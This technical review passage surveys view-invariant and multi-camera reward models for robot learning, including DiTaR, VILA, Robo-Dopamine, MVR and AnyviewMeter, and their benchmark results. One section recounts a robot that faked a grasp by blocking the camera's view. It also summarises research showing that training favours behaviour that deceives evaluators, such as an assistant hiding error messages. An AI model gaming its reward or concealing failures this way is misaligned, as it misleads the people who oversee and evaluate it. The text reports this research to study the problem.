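Li and colleagues trained policies on 12 MetaWorld tasks and four ManiSkill tasks. Every policy received the simulator's sparse reward for success and a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. All but one group also received a learned reward. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, at the end of training.

| Learned reward | MetaWorld | ManiSkill |
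|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 74.6 |
| VIPER | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1 | 30.8 |
| ReWiND | 65.2 | 55.0 |
| DiTaR | 94.3 | 87.5 |

On ManiSkill, DiTaR was the only learned reward that did better than using no learned reward. It still relied on the sparse reward, which indicated when the policy had succeeded. Outside a simulator, that signal would have to come from a person, a sensor or another model. DiTaR was also trained on broader data than the other learned rewards, which complicates the comparison here as it does in the camera tests.

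To test the two-stage code, the researchers replaced it with a code from a single encoder that learned to reconstruct video without any instruction. They retrained the predictor and kept the rest of the method. Final success on MetaWorld fell from 94.3% to 67.2%. Policies needed an average of 46% of the training budget to reach 80% success, compared with 24% for the full method. In both averages, a task that never reached 80% counts as using the whole budget.

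This is good evidence that the two-stage code makes a better reward, but not that it does so by removing the viewpoint. Li and colleagues don't report moving the camera during policy training, and their camera tests cover only the complete DiTaR. Running those tests on the single-encoder version would show whether the reward is steadier because of the split.

The real-robot result has a similar limit. The team recorded 150 demonstrations with a Franka arm on three tasks: putting an object in a basket, a bottle on a plate and a knife on a glove. They scored the same recordings with each reward model, then trained policies by offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored attempts without new trials. The policy trained on DiTaR's rewards succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts, against 13 for ReWiND, 8 for Diffusion Reward and 5 for VIPER. The gap is large even for a sample of 30 attempts. However,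 the data were all demonstrations, so a policy that simply copied them might also have done well, and the comparison doesn't include one.

### Corrupting the execution instead of the view

An encoder that learns to discard irrelevant change may also discard relevant change, and camera tests can't detect this. Li and colleagues shuffled whole sections of expert videos and also tried two finer corruptions, shuffling nearby frames and jittering the sequence by up to two frames. The table gives the percentage change in reward, which should be negative because corrupting a video should lower its reward.

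| Corruption | Videos | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby frames shuffled | MetaWorld | −22.2 | −0.6 | −10.2 | +0.1 |
| Frames jittered | MetaWorld | −19.1 | −0.3 | −4.7 | +1.5 |
| Nearby frames shuffled | Real robot | −3.2 | +0.1 | −10.0 | +0.2 |
| Frames jittered | Real robot | −4.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 | +0.6 |

ReWiND's reward barely responded to either corruption, although it changed by 30% or more in the camera tests on the same two groups of videos. VIPER's reward responded, and on real videos it fell further than DiTaR's. When the researchers jittered only the middle third of each MetaWorld video, drops in VIPER's reward located the jittered part almost as well as drops in DiTaR's (0.91 against 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). VIPER did badly in the camera and lighting tests, so a model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

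Duplicating frames, which imitates a robot that has stopped making progress, affected rewards on 16 real-robot videos much as it did on Bridge. It lowered DiTaR's reward by 26.4% and raised VIPER's by 5.3% and Diffusion Reward's by 6.8%. VIPER's rise makes sense because an unchanging picture is very easy to predict.

DiTaR's reward changed much less when the researchers made the videos drift backwards, the corruption closest to undoing the task. It fell by only 1.6% on the real recordings and 2.4% on Bridge. In the earlier camera tests, turning the camera by 8° changed DiTaR's reward on real videos by 4.3%. The 1.6% and 4.3% figures may come from different clips, but they suggest that a modest camera movement can affect the reward more than a robot partly reversing its work.

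All these corruptions are also somewhat artificial. Shuffled frames make objects jump, but a real failure can involve smooth motion, as when a gripper closes just beside a cup. Policy training provides some evidence on more natural failures. At a fixed moment in the attempt, DiTaR's reward generally rose on all 12 MetaWorld tasks as the policies improved. But the policies were learning to increase that reward, so some rise would be likely even if the reward measured the task poorly.

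### Invariance in the change between frames

Jeong and colleagues also focus on change, but they train explicitly for invariance to viewpoint. Their method, VILA, uses latent actions, which are short codes for what happened between two images. One network infers the code from a pair of images up to 10 steps apart. Another predicts the later image's features from the code and the earlier image's features. They argue that control doesn't require the whole scene's embedding to be view-invariant, because that embedding also describes the background and layout.

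Change is not automatically the same from every camera. A cube that slides left in one view may move towards the lens in another. VILA therefore uses the robot's recorded motor commands to decide which codes should match. If dᵢⱼ is the mean squared difference between two command sequences, their codes get the matching weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/β) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ/β)

A contrastive loss pulls codes together in proportion to this weight, regardless of which cameras they came from. With the published β of 0.001, a difference of 0.001 between commands cuts the weight to 37% of its value for identical commands. Another loss makes the similarities among all the codes in a batch follow the similarities among the commands.

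Computing a latent action requires a later image, which a robot doesn't yet have when it must act. Another network therefore learns to predict the latent action from the current image alone, and this network becomes the policy's visual encoder. The table shows success rates in simulation, in per cent. The viewpoints and the standard image-recognition network are the same as in the group's comparison with ReViWo.

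| Task | VILA, training views | VILA, new views | Standard network, training views | Standard network, new views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 99.5 | 94.7 | 97.0 | 77.0 |
| Precise pick and place | 69.0 | 19.8 | 57.0 | 8.7 |
| Stack three blocks | 69.0 | 53.7 | 64.0 | 23.7 |
| Load a coffee machine | 63.0 | 12.7 | 63.0 | 0.4 |
| Put a mug away | 56.8 | 27.9 | 55.5 | 9.7 |

VILA did better from new viewpoints on every task, but its success rate fell by more than half on the two tasks that require the most precision. On a real robot arm, its success rate from new viewpoints averaged 63.3% on a pick-and-place task and 85.0% on a drawer task, compared with 3.3% and 0% for the standard network. The extra training views for the real tasks came from an image generator, so these results may partly depend on the generator's quality.

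In an ablation on the block-lifting task, encoding change by itself helped little. With only the basic latent-action loss, the success rate from new viewpoints was 79.5%, compared with 77.0% for the standard network. Adding an ordinary contrastive loss that matches the same movement across cameras raised it to 90.0%, and adding the command-based weights and the remaining loss raised it to 94.7%.

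Jeong and colleagues also checked that the encoder hadn't become invariant by losing the robot's movement. VILA scored 2.50 for camera mixing on new viewpoints before policy training, compared with ReViWo's 1.83. A score of 2.50 is equivalent to an even mixture of about 12 of the 25 cameras. They also measured how much the upcoming commands varied among each image's nearest neighbours, where lower is better. VILA scored 0.93 and ReViWo 1.13, so VILA's neighbours came from more cameras and were followed by more similar movements.

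VILA was tested only on policies that imitate demonstrations. A reward based on it would share the weakness of Kim and colleagues' arm-position loss, because its training makes the codes for identical motor commands more similar whether or not the gripper holds the cup. DiTaR has no such loss term and doesn't need motor commands or several cameras.

### What decides where the viewpoint goes

DiTaR's decoder has to predict everything in V₁, including the effects of a moving camera, so the two codes together must capture those effects as well as their capacity allows. But the loss does not require that information to go into the discarded code.

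The instruction is a weak guide for the split because it stays the same throughout a video. "Open the drawer" accompanies both the reach for the handle and the final pull, so it can't specify how far the drawer moves in a particular clip. In the first stage, only z_irr, the supposedly irrelevant code, can hold that information. In the second stage, z_rel can encode anything that still reduces the error, whether or not it concerns the task. The frozen decoder limits this somewhat because it receives z_rel through an input it learned to use for instructions.

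DiTaR's design resembles that of UniVLA, an earlier method presented in *Learning to Act Anywhere with Task-centric Latent Actions* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). UniVLA also trains one code with the instruction present and another with it removed. Bu and colleagues intended the first, "task-irrelevant" code to absorb camera movement, among other things. Policies pretrained to predict the second code succeeded in 88.7% of simulated tasks, but policies pretrained on the first still succeeded in 56.5%. The task-irrelevant code may therefore contain useful information about actions, though later training on demonstrations with real motor commands could also account for much of that success.

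Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*. They rebuilt UniVLA's two-stage training for single MetaWorld tasks with distracting background videos, and it did not improve on a plain latent-action model. They give the same reason, that the instruction is constant within one task and so provides no guidance from step to step. DiTaR learns from many tasks at once, so its instructions vary between videos and the failure may not fully carry over.

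Limiting the size of a code doesn't ensure that it keeps task-relevant information either. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with background videos, colour changes and a shaking camera. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, they argue that a narrow code can favour noise because noise may explain more of the change in the picture than the action does. This could help DiTaR's first stage, since camera movement alters nearly every pixel and z_irr should capture it early, but only if the camera moves in the training videos. DROID and Bridge supplied 57% of DiTaR's training data, all from external cameras, which usually stay still during an attempt.

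In Nikulin and colleagues' 2025 experiments, labelling about 2.5% of the data with true motor commands while learning the latent actions raised the resulting policies' normalised scores 4.2-fold on average. Their 2026 paper instead trains the model to predict a vision-language model's embedding of the next image, produced with a prompt to ignore the background and focus on the arm and the object. Success with distracting backgrounds rose up to sixfold, but the paper didn't test moving cameras.

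*MVP-LAM* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing incentive to discard viewpoint. The model infers a latent action from one camera's video and must use it to predict the next frame from another camera. The latent action is a code of only 16 bits, so any bits that describe the first camera's viewpoint are unavailable for the action and don't help predict the second camera's frame. Training on the same multi-camera videos without this cross-camera prediction produced codes that were less informative about the robot's actions.

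The MVP-LAM team then compared their model with UniVLA on about 3,700 pairs of frames in which an image generator had changed the camera viewpoint of the second frame. The changes were small, with standard deviations of 3 cm and about 4° on each axis. UniVLA's attention shifted noticeably with the camera, while MVP-LAM's stayed on the gripper and objects. MVP-LAM's codes also kept more information about the true action. As with VILA, the researchers tested the codes on policies but did not use them to compute a reward.

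The exchange requires video from several cameras at once, but offsets of up to four frames between the cameras made almost no difference to the codes. DiTaR already trains on DROID and Bridge, which both include recordings from more than one camera, so it may be possible to add a similar loss to its second stage using that data.

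## What a single camera cannot show

Even a perfectly view-invariant encoder, which discards all information about the viewpoint, can't supply facts about the scene that the camera didn't record.

Suppose two physical states, s₁ and s₂, produce the same image from one camera. A reward model that computes its score from that image must give both states the same score, r. If their true progress is p₁ and p₂, then

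|r − p₁| + |r − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

If two states produce the same camera image, a reward model that sees only that image gives them the same score. If the states differ in progress, at least one score is wrong by half the difference or more. A larger network or more training data can't change this.

When an image could show more than one state of the task, the model's best score is the average of the possible progress values, weighted by how often each state occurs with that image. Say a robot has to stack two cubes, and an image from camera A could show either a finished stack (progress 1) or one cube standing behind the other (progress 0.6). If the stack is finished in 75% of the cases that produce this image, the score with the smallest mean squared error is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.90. Camera B looks from the side and shows which case it is, so its best scores are 1 and 0.6. Switching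 from A to B raises the score by 0.10 for the finished stack and lowers it by 0.30 for the cube behind. Even a model that makes the best possible estimate from each image should therefore give different scores for different views.

Forcing the cameras to agree would make the reward worse. Camera A's images of the two states are identical, so their embeddings are too. If camera B's embedding has to match A's in each state, B's two embeddings must also be identical. Camera B's best score is then 0.90 in both states, and its mean absolute error rises from zero to 0.15 even though the cross-view spread falls to zero. A perfectly invariant encoder loses any distinction that isn't visible from every camera.

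An encoder can remove a view offset without this loss when both views reveal the same facts about the task. In the earlier cosine example, both cameras' embeddings contained the progress p and differed only in the view component w, so dropping w would lose no information about progress. The size of an offset doesn't show whether removing it would lose information, so someone has to check what each image shows, as the annotators did for Liang and colleagues' benchmark.

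### Depth and occlusion

It is not unusual for different scenes to produce nearly identical images, though exact matches are rare. Tu and colleagues give the example of a cube resting on another cube, which can look to a camera like a cube behind the lower one. With 4 cm cubes and the earlier camera (256-pixel image, 60° field of view) looking down at 30° from 1 metre away, a cube on the table about 7 cm behind the lower cube appears in almost the same place as a cube on top of it. The cube behind is 8 cm farther from the lens, so it looks about 8.2 pixels wide instead of 8.9, a difference of less than a pixel. Shadows and partly hidden edges give further clues. A side view from table height would clearly distinguish the two arrangements.

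Their other example is a gripper that approaches its target along the camera's line of sight. If a gripper 10 cm wide moves 5 cm towards this camera from 1 metre away, its width in the image grows from about 22 to 23 pixels and its position stays the same. Moving 5 cm sideways instead would shift it by 11 pixels.

In both examples the image still contains some evidence, so a sharper image or a camera that measures depth could help. Neither helps if the robot's arm covers the cubes. Knowing the camera's exact position doesn't help either, as Tu and colleagues point out, because geometry can't recover what the arm hides. Earlier frames sometimes help, if they show the gripper lowering the cube into place. For a reward model that takes video, the argument therefore applies to pairs of whole clips that look the same.

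### The grasp that only looked like one

*Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's account of work with DeepMind, describes a well-known case. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the one closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the robot on it. In one task, the robot was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that viewpoint.

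The evaluator here was a person, who presumably knew what a grasp looks like, but one camera showed too little depth to tell a hand around an object from a hand in front of it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. The lines made the two states look different without changing the evaluator or the camera.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses such failures mathematically. In its model, an evaluator sees only observations, forms a belief about what happened and scores the expected result under that belief. Training then favours behaviour that looks good to the evaluator. The paper proves that if the resulting policy is worse than the best one, it must lead the evaluator to overestimate its performance more than the best policy does, give up some real performance to make a good impression, or both. The main examples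 are software assistants, such as one that hides error messages, but a reward model that relies on a camera can be in the same position.

Training can also make an accurate reward estimate inaccurate. In the cube example, 0.90 was the best score because 75% of such images showed a finished stack. If placing the cube behind is easier than stacking it, a policy trained on this reward may learn to do that instead. Once only 10% of these images show a finished stack, the best score is 0.64, but a frozen reward model still gives 0.90. Lang and colleagues show that the mismatch disappears if the evaluator knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly about it, conditions they call unrealistic.

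### Rewards from several cameras

With several cameras, two states are indistinguishable only if they look the same from every camera. A second camera therefore helps most if it can see what is hidden from the first. If the arm blocks both views, the scores computed from them may agree closely and still be wrong.

The simplest method is to average the cameras' scores. *RMTL* (Ateş, Kahraman and Topal, 2026) does this with six simulated cameras around a robot arm that has to pick up a cube. Its vision-language model gave substantially different scores to six images of the same moment, and the average varied more smoothly over time than the score from a single wide view. The experiments don't show whether the extra cameras improved the policy, because the comparison of one camera with six used a single prompt for the whole task, which neither version learned.

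Averaging the scores can also understate a failure that only one camera shows. If that camera's score drops by 0.6 and the scores from five others stay the same, the average drops by only 0.1. The alternative is to let one network process all the images together.

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, take this approach with one camera in front of the robot and one on each wrist. Their reward model is a vision-language model that compares a "before" and an "after" image from each camera. It also gets front-camera pictures of the task's start and end for reference. Its output is a percentage h, which the training data define from the progress before and after:

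h = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before) for an advance

h = (p_after − p_before) / p_before for a setback

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as +50% because it completes half of what remained, while falling back from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as −25% because it loses a quarter of what the robot had achieved. Progress accumulated from these percentages always stays between 0 and 1.

The researchers prompted the model to judge the overall layout from the front view and the grip from the wrist views. If any view shows a failure that rules out success, it should override the others. For example, if a grasp looks successful from the front but a wrist camera shows an empty gripper, the model should give a low score, whereas averaging the views would give partial credit. During training, the researchers also hid cameras at random so that the model wouldn't rely too much on any one of them.

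In a test of the extra views, versions of the eight-billion-parameter model each classified every attempt in 180 recordings of real robots as a success, a partial success or a failure.

| Input | Stacking blocks | Folding clothes | Clearing a desk | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera | 50 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 83.9% |
| Several cameras | 56 of 60 | 54 of 60 | 57 of 60 | 92.8% |

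The extra cameras cut mistakes from 29 to 13. Tan and colleagues credit the model's ability to check another angle when something blocks one view. They don't separate the attempts with blocked views from the rest, so some of the gain could come from the wrist cameras' close-ups.

The extra views also helped the model put frames in order. With densely sampled frames, its average rank correlation over seven datasets rose from 0.89 to 0.94. A smaller version with three billion parameters reached 0.93 with several cameras, so adding views helped more than using the larger model. Results improved on every dataset except EgoDex, which consists of first-person videos of people and probably has no second view to add.

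None of this measures the effect of the extra cameras on a trained policy. Policies trained with the full system succeeded in 95.2% of attempts on eight real tasks, but Tan and colleagues did not repeat the training with one camera. Their ablation of "multi-perspective fusion" removes ways of calculating progress but keeps the same cameras. More views also don't guarantee a stable score, as Liang and colleagues found when they changed the primary camera. Some quantities, such as the force on a part during insertion, may not be visible from any viewpoint. Tan and colleagues plan to add touch and sound.

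*Multiview Progress Prediction of Robot Activities* (Zoppellari, Becattini and colleagues, 2026) compares progress estimators trained on recordings from a two-armed robot with a camera on its head and one on each arm. The average error was 4.9 percentage points with all three cameras, 6.2 with the head camera alone, and 9.4 and 10.0 with each arm camera alone. On clips of only the last quarter of a task, the error was 6.8 points with all three cameras and 28.4 with the head camera alone.

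Missing evidence explains only a small part of that wider gap. When the researchers trained on random segments instead of whole videos, the errors on the last quarter fell to 4.8 and 6.4. The head camera had already shown enough, but the model trained on whole videos had probably relied on elapsed time. The extra cameras also didn't help with every task, and for pushing a chair, the head camera alone did better (5.4 against 6.3). The labels rise with time through successful demonstrations, so the study doesn't test whether more cameras help detect failure.

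### MVR: one camera at a time

*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses several viewpoints without needing two images of the same moment. It trains simulated humanoids and robot grippers, and renders one in every nine attempts as a video from one of four viewpoints chosen at random. A video-and-text model called ViCLIP scores each 64-frame segment against a description such as "a humanoid robot running". Video matters because a score based on single images can reward a robot for holding whichever pose looks most like running.

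The policy doesn't receive these scores directly. Instead, the system learns a function f(s) that rates the simulator's physical state. For two video segments with text similarities a and b, let F_a and F_b be the averages of f over their states. Training adjusts f so that

σ(F_a − F_b) ≈ σ(a − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The two segments can come from different cameras, which creates a bias because some viewpoints tend to produce higher similarities whatever the robot does. A second loss makes similarities between state embeddings follow those between video embeddings. This is meant to average out the part specific to each view.

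Because f takes the state as input, changing the camera between steps can't make the reward jump. The function can also separate two states that look the same from one viewpoint, if videos from another viewpoint have shown the difference. But f needs the exact state, which is usually unavailable outside a simulator.

The full reward adds a visual term to the simulator's task reward:

r = r_task + w · average of ln σ(f(s) − f(s′))

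The states s′ come from the ten recorded sequences that best match the text, and w is a weight between 0.01 and 0.5. The term is meant to fade as the robot's behaviour approaches those examples, so that the visual score doesn't permanently interfere with the task. On a sitting task, its average size at the end of successful attempts fell to about 23% of its early-training value. The formula gives ln ½, or −0.69, when f(s) equals f(s′), and raising f(s) further still increases the reward, although Luo and colleagues say the term approaches zero.

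The table shows average returns on four humanoid tasks, where the maximum is 1,000.

| Task | No visual reward | Worst single camera | Best single camera | Random camera each time | All four cameras together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 577 | 912 | 931 | 919 | 879 |
| Run | 648 | 568 | 875 | 749 | 673 |
| Slide (walk over slopes) | 515 | 560 | 658 | 735 | 596 |
| Sit on a movable chair | 512 | 452 | 724 | 757 | 511 |

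The best camera depended on the task. Among fixed cameras, side views worked best for sitting, possibly because they show the distance to the chair. Choosing cameras at random avoids having to find the best one, but it did worse than the best fixed camera for running. It did better for sitting, but the lead was small compared with the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 110.

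Giving ViCLIP all four views together required four times as much rendering and encoding and lowered the return on every task. Luo and colleagues suggest that joining the videos disrupts the continuity of fast movements. A model built for a single continuous video may not be able to use the extra information in four views.

The visual term also couldn't replace the task reward. Without the task reward, returns stayed below 8 on all four tasks.

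### The price of more cameras

On a real robot, each extra view needs a camera, a mount and a data connection. *UniviewVLA* (2026), a paper on a robot policy, avoided costly changes to its two-armed robot by using only the right arm, and moved the unused left wrist camera to the side of the scene on an extension cable. More views also mean more computation. With three cameras, Robo-Dopamine processes eight images per comparison instead of the four it would need with one, and Tan and colleagues already describe the model's slowness as a possible bottleneck in training.

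The images also have to be synchronised. If a gripper moves at half a metre per second and one camera lags by 50 milliseconds, the two images show the gripper in positions 2.5 cm apart. Near the end of a task, one image could show the gripper holding the cube while the other shows the cube already released.

An added camera can show what the others miss, but it can also end up in the wrong place. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) reports tests of policies trained on human demonstrations. On one task, the wrist cameras couldn't see a chair in the way, and the robot completed 20% of the task, compared with 82.5% when it also had a head camera. On another, adding the head camera made performance worse because the robot couldn't reproduce the head positions from the demonstrations, so its images didn't match the training data.

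If each camera has a 2% chance of being knocked in a week, the chance that at least one of three gets knocked is about 6%. Averaging the three scores would reduce the effect of one moved camera to a third. But if any view showing a failure overrides the others, one moved camera could make every successful attempt look like a failure.

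## Telling the reward model where its cameras are

Time-contrastive networks, MARVL and DiTaR are all designed to keep the viewpoint from influencing the reward. Another approach is to give the reward model the camera's position, orientation and lens as extra input, so that it can interpret each image accordingly. AnyviewMeter, which Tu and colleagues published in September 2026, does this for Robometer, adapting a separate copy to each task.

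Forcing views from different cameras to match can discard details that only some cameras show. A reward model given the camera's viewpoint can still use those details, but its scores for the same state can differ when one camera shows less, so supplying the viewpoint doesn't guarantee a view offset of zero.

### Six numbers for each ray

Every point in an image lies on a ray, a straight line from the camera into the scene. AnyviewMeter describes the ray by its direction d, which is three numbers with a combined length of 1, and its moment m, which is three more:

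m = c × d

Here c is the camera's position and × is the cross product, which gives a vector at right angles to the two being multiplied. The length of m is the distance from the ray's line to the coordinate origin, which is the robot's base in the real-robot tests. The six numbers, known as Plücker coordinates, identify one line in space. The direction depends on the lens as well as the camera's orientation, so changing the field of view also changes the rays.

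Suppose a camera is at (1, 0, 0), in metres, and one of its rays has direction (0, 1, 0). The ray's moment is (0, 0, 1). Moving the camera forward along the ray changes none of the six numbers, because the ray stays on the same line. Sliding it 10 cm along the first axis changes the moment to (0, 0, 1.1).

The rays can resolve the earlier ambiguity between sliding the camera sideways and pushing the cube, because the slide changes the rays' moments and the push doesn't change the rays at all. But the moments only change if someone updates the recorded camera position after the slide.

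Rays also help to relate two cameras. For rays 1 and 2, the reciprocal product is

d₁ · m₂ + m₁ · d₂

It is zero if the two lines meet or are parallel. Otherwise, its size is the shortest distance between the lines multiplied by the sine of the angle between them, and the two image points can't show the same physical point. The image points may show different physical points even when the value is zero, because an object may block one ray before the lines cross.

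### Adding the rays to Robometer

Robometer's vision network turns each of the 64 cells in a 256-pixel image into a token, a list of numbers that the rest of the model processes. AnyviewMeter computes the ray through the centre of each cell. A small network converts the ray's six numbers into a list as long as the token, and the model adds this list to the token.

The rays also enter the model's attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information. Each token has a query q and a key k, and a larger product q · k means that the first token takes more information from the second. In three of the model's 36 layers, AnyviewMeter adds a ray term to each query (a) and each key (b), with a weight α:

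(q + αa) · (k + αb) = q · k + α(q · b + a · k) + α²(a · b)

The first term on the right compares appearances, the middle one mixes appearance with geometry, and the last compares only the rays. Before training, a · b is proportional to the reciprocal product, so attention can give more or less weight to a pair of cells depending on whether they could show the same point. Training can change that relationship.

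Both additions start at zero, so the rays don't change Robometer's calculations at first. Its original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts about 74 million other parameters. Of these, 5 million process the rays, and most of the rest are small corrections to the frozen weights. A full training run with two cameras took about 3.6 hours on one RTX 5090 graphics card.

### Results with one camera

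The main tests use four tasks in the ManiSkill simulator: picking up a cube, pushing a cube, stacking cubes and inserting a peg. Each task has 420 attempts for training and 120 for testing, with true progress computed from the simulator's state. Failed attempts have no progress labels, so the error figures exclude them. The training cameras cover directions up to 90° to either side, and some test cameras are up to 61° outside that range.

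With one camera, Tu and colleagues report the effect of the rays only for picking up a cube. The table gives mean absolute error.

| Test cameras | Original Robometer | Fine-tuned on images alone | Fine-tuned with rays | Reduction due to rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the training directions | 0.202 | 0.107 | 0.078 | 27% |
| Slightly outside them | 0.204 | 0.106 | 0.090 | 15% |
| Far outside them | 0.194 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 14% |
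| Narrower field of view | 0.216 | 0.117 | 0.092 | 21% |

Fine-tuning on images alone roughly halved the error, which suggests that the main problem was the original model's poor fit to the task. On the other three tasks, the original model's error ranged from 0.15 to 0.30 and varied by less than 0.03 between camera groups.

The rays then reduced the error for every group, but they helped most with cameras inside the training range, which suggests that their main benefit was not in handling unfamiliar directions. The cross-view spread fell by about a sixth, from 0.041–0.057 to 0.034–0.048, so the cameras agreed somewhat better.

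Picking up a cube is also a mild test, since the image-only model did no worse from camera directions far outside the training range than from those within it. On two other tasks its error about doubled, from 0.074 to 0.163 for pushing a cube and from 0.059 to 0.112 for inserting a peg. Testing a single camera with rays on those tasks would show more clearly whether knowing the viewpoint helps when an unfamiliar viewpoint raises the error.

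### Combining two cameras

Describing a camera's rays can't reveal what the arm blocks from view, so AnyviewMeter can also take a second camera. Averaging the scores from two cameras can give a worse result than using the better camera alone. On 30 attempts at picking up a cube, the original Robometer's scores from its best camera had a correlation of 0.788. Averaging them with the scores from the worst camera cut the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five cameras gave 0.501.

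An average tends to follow whichever score changes more. If a good camera's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while a bad one's falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.50 even though the task has advanced. Giving more weight to cameras with a better view doesn't reliably fix this. For peg insertion, weighting by visibility gave a correlation of 0.646, compared with 0.743 for equal weights.

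AnyviewMeter instead alternates frames from cameras A and B in one sequence. In the original Robometer, a token can take information only from earlier tokens, which prevents the model from using future frames. With two cameras, this rule would let B's frame use A's frame from the same instant, but A's frame couldn't use B's. AnyviewMeter lets all tokens from the same instant exchange information and still hides later instants.

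The one exception is that a frame can't read its own progress token, where the model gathers its estimate. It can read the other camera's, which encourages the model to combine the views. The final score comes from the progress token of the last camera in the sequence. None of this adds parameters, but swapping the order of the cameras can still change the score.

The next table averages the error over the four camera groups.

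| Task | One camera, images alone | Two cameras, scores averaged | Two cameras, AnyviewMeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.035 |
| Push a cube | 0.102 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Stack cubes | 0.142 | 0.146 | 0.046 |
| Insert a peg | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.029 |

AnyviewMeter's error was 41% to 69% below that of the averaged scores, depending on the task and camera group. It also changed little with the test camera, rising from 0.033 to 0.043 for the distant views that had most increased the image-only model's error. Part of that stability must come from the set-up, because the second camera stayed at the same standard position in every test.

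### How much of the gain comes from the rays

An ablation on picking up a cube separates the effects of the changes. These figures are for the cameras far outside the training directions.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Image-only scores from two cameras, averaged | 0.1014 |
| Both cameras in one sequence, original attention rule | 0.0494 |
| Same-instant frames exchange information, no rays | 0.0371 |
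| The same, with rays | 0.0335 |

Processing both cameras together accounts for about three quarters of the total reduction in error, even without rays or the new attention rule. The attention rule accounts for most of the rest, although the third-row model also had up to twice as many training steps as the second-row model. The rays contribute about 5% of the total reduction, lowering the error by about 10% compared with the model without them.

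With two cameras, adding rays only to the image tokens raised the error slightly to 0.0403, although this method had helped with one camera. Adding rays only in attention lowered the error to 0.0354. Each configuration was trained only once, so differences this small could be partly due to chance.

The rule that stops a frame from reading its own progress token mattered more for stacking cubes. Letting simultaneous frames exchange information without the rule raised the error from 0.052 to 0.079, and adding the rule lowered it to 0.045.

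### The test on a real robot

Tu and colleagues also recorded a Franka arm doing three tasks with cups, using one fixed camera and one on the wrist. Progress labels rose steadily with time, so to keep the models from simply tracking time, the researchers reversed, froze or partly rewound many of the training clips and changed the labels to match.

Across normal and altered test clips, the average error was 0.160 for the original Robometer, 0.103 for the image-only model with its two scores averaged, and 0.081 for AnyviewMeter, about 21% lower than the image-only model. On reversed clips, AnyviewMeter's rank correlation was between 0.90 and 0.93, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 for the image-only model.

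This is encouraging for tasks in which work can come undone, but the demonstrations contain no real failures. The test didn't include a version without rays, so the improvement may come mostly from joint processing, as it did in simulation. The outside camera was fixed, so the test doesn't show how well the model performs when that camera moves. Tu and colleagues also haven't yet trained a policy with AnyviewMeter's scores as rewards.

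### When the recorded camera position is wrong

A calibration error gives AnyviewMeter rays that pass through the wrong part of the scene. An orientation error of 1° displaces a ray by about 1.7 cm at a distance of 1 metre, almost half the width of a 4 cm cube, and by about 3.5 cm at 2 metres. The ray's moment is also wrong, because it depends on the camera's position and the ray's direction. Rays from two cameras that meet in the scene may then appear to miss each other.

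A small error may still be tolerable because the grid of rays is coarse. With a 60° field of view, the rays through neighbouring cells are about 14 cm apart at 1 metre, eight times the displacement caused by a 1° error. If the same error is present during fine-tuning and later use, the model can probably learn to compensate for some of it. A camera that moves after fine-tuning is more dangerous, because the recorded rays no longer match the images. Tu and colleagues haven't measured how either kind of error affects the scores.

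Even a fresh calibration can be off by more than 2 cm. *Checkerboard No More* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested calibration with a camera at 25 positions around a real robot. A standard routine using a printed board and eight robot movements came within 2 cm at 40% of the positions and gave no result at six of them. The paper's method, HECK, fits a 3D model of the arm to depth images and came within 2 cm at 76%.

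HECK can also detect and follow a moved camera. In 23 of 25 recordings in which the camera moved by 6 to 55 cm, its estimate of the camera's position returned to within 3 cm in four frames or fewer. It needs a depth camera and a moving robot, and processing eight frames takes about two minutes. It could update a reward model's camera record after the camera is knocked, but by then the model would have computed some rewards from the wrong rays.

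Existing datasets can contain much larger errors. *CtRNet-X* (2024) used the camera positions in 10 DROID recordings to draw the robot's outline over the images. The drawn and actual outlines overlapped by only 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 after re-estimation. An error of a few centimetres would normally leave much more overlap, so some records may have been badly wrong or used a different coordinate convention.

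Tests on policies give conflicting results on how much such errors matter. VersaCamVLA, which also takes rays as input, performed almost as well when Han and colleagues gave it false positions. The policy in *AxisGuide* (2026) receives images with the robot's movement axes drawn on them. With a 3 cm position error and rotation errors of up to 6°, it succeeded 61% to 63% of the time, compared with 66% without errors and 52% for a policy without the drawing.

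*PEAfowl* (2026) reports a much steeper decline. This policy uses depth images and camera positions to locate image patches in 3D, then combines patches that appear close together but come from different cameras. Its success rate fell from 72.4% to 66.4% with typical errors of 5 mm and 1° on each axis, to 49.2% with 15 mm and 3°, and to 32.4% with 30 mm and 5°. The test also included small errors in the lens parameters.

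This is probably because a wrong position makes PEAfowl combine the wrong patches, although its test doesn't isolate the cause. VersaCamVLA's network can learn how much to rely on the rays, and it also receives ordinary images. AnyviewMeter has features of both designs. Its rays are a learned addition to a model that already works from images, but its attention compares rays between cameras. Rerunning its tests with false camera positions would show which policy it resembles more.

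### What policies show about camera geometry

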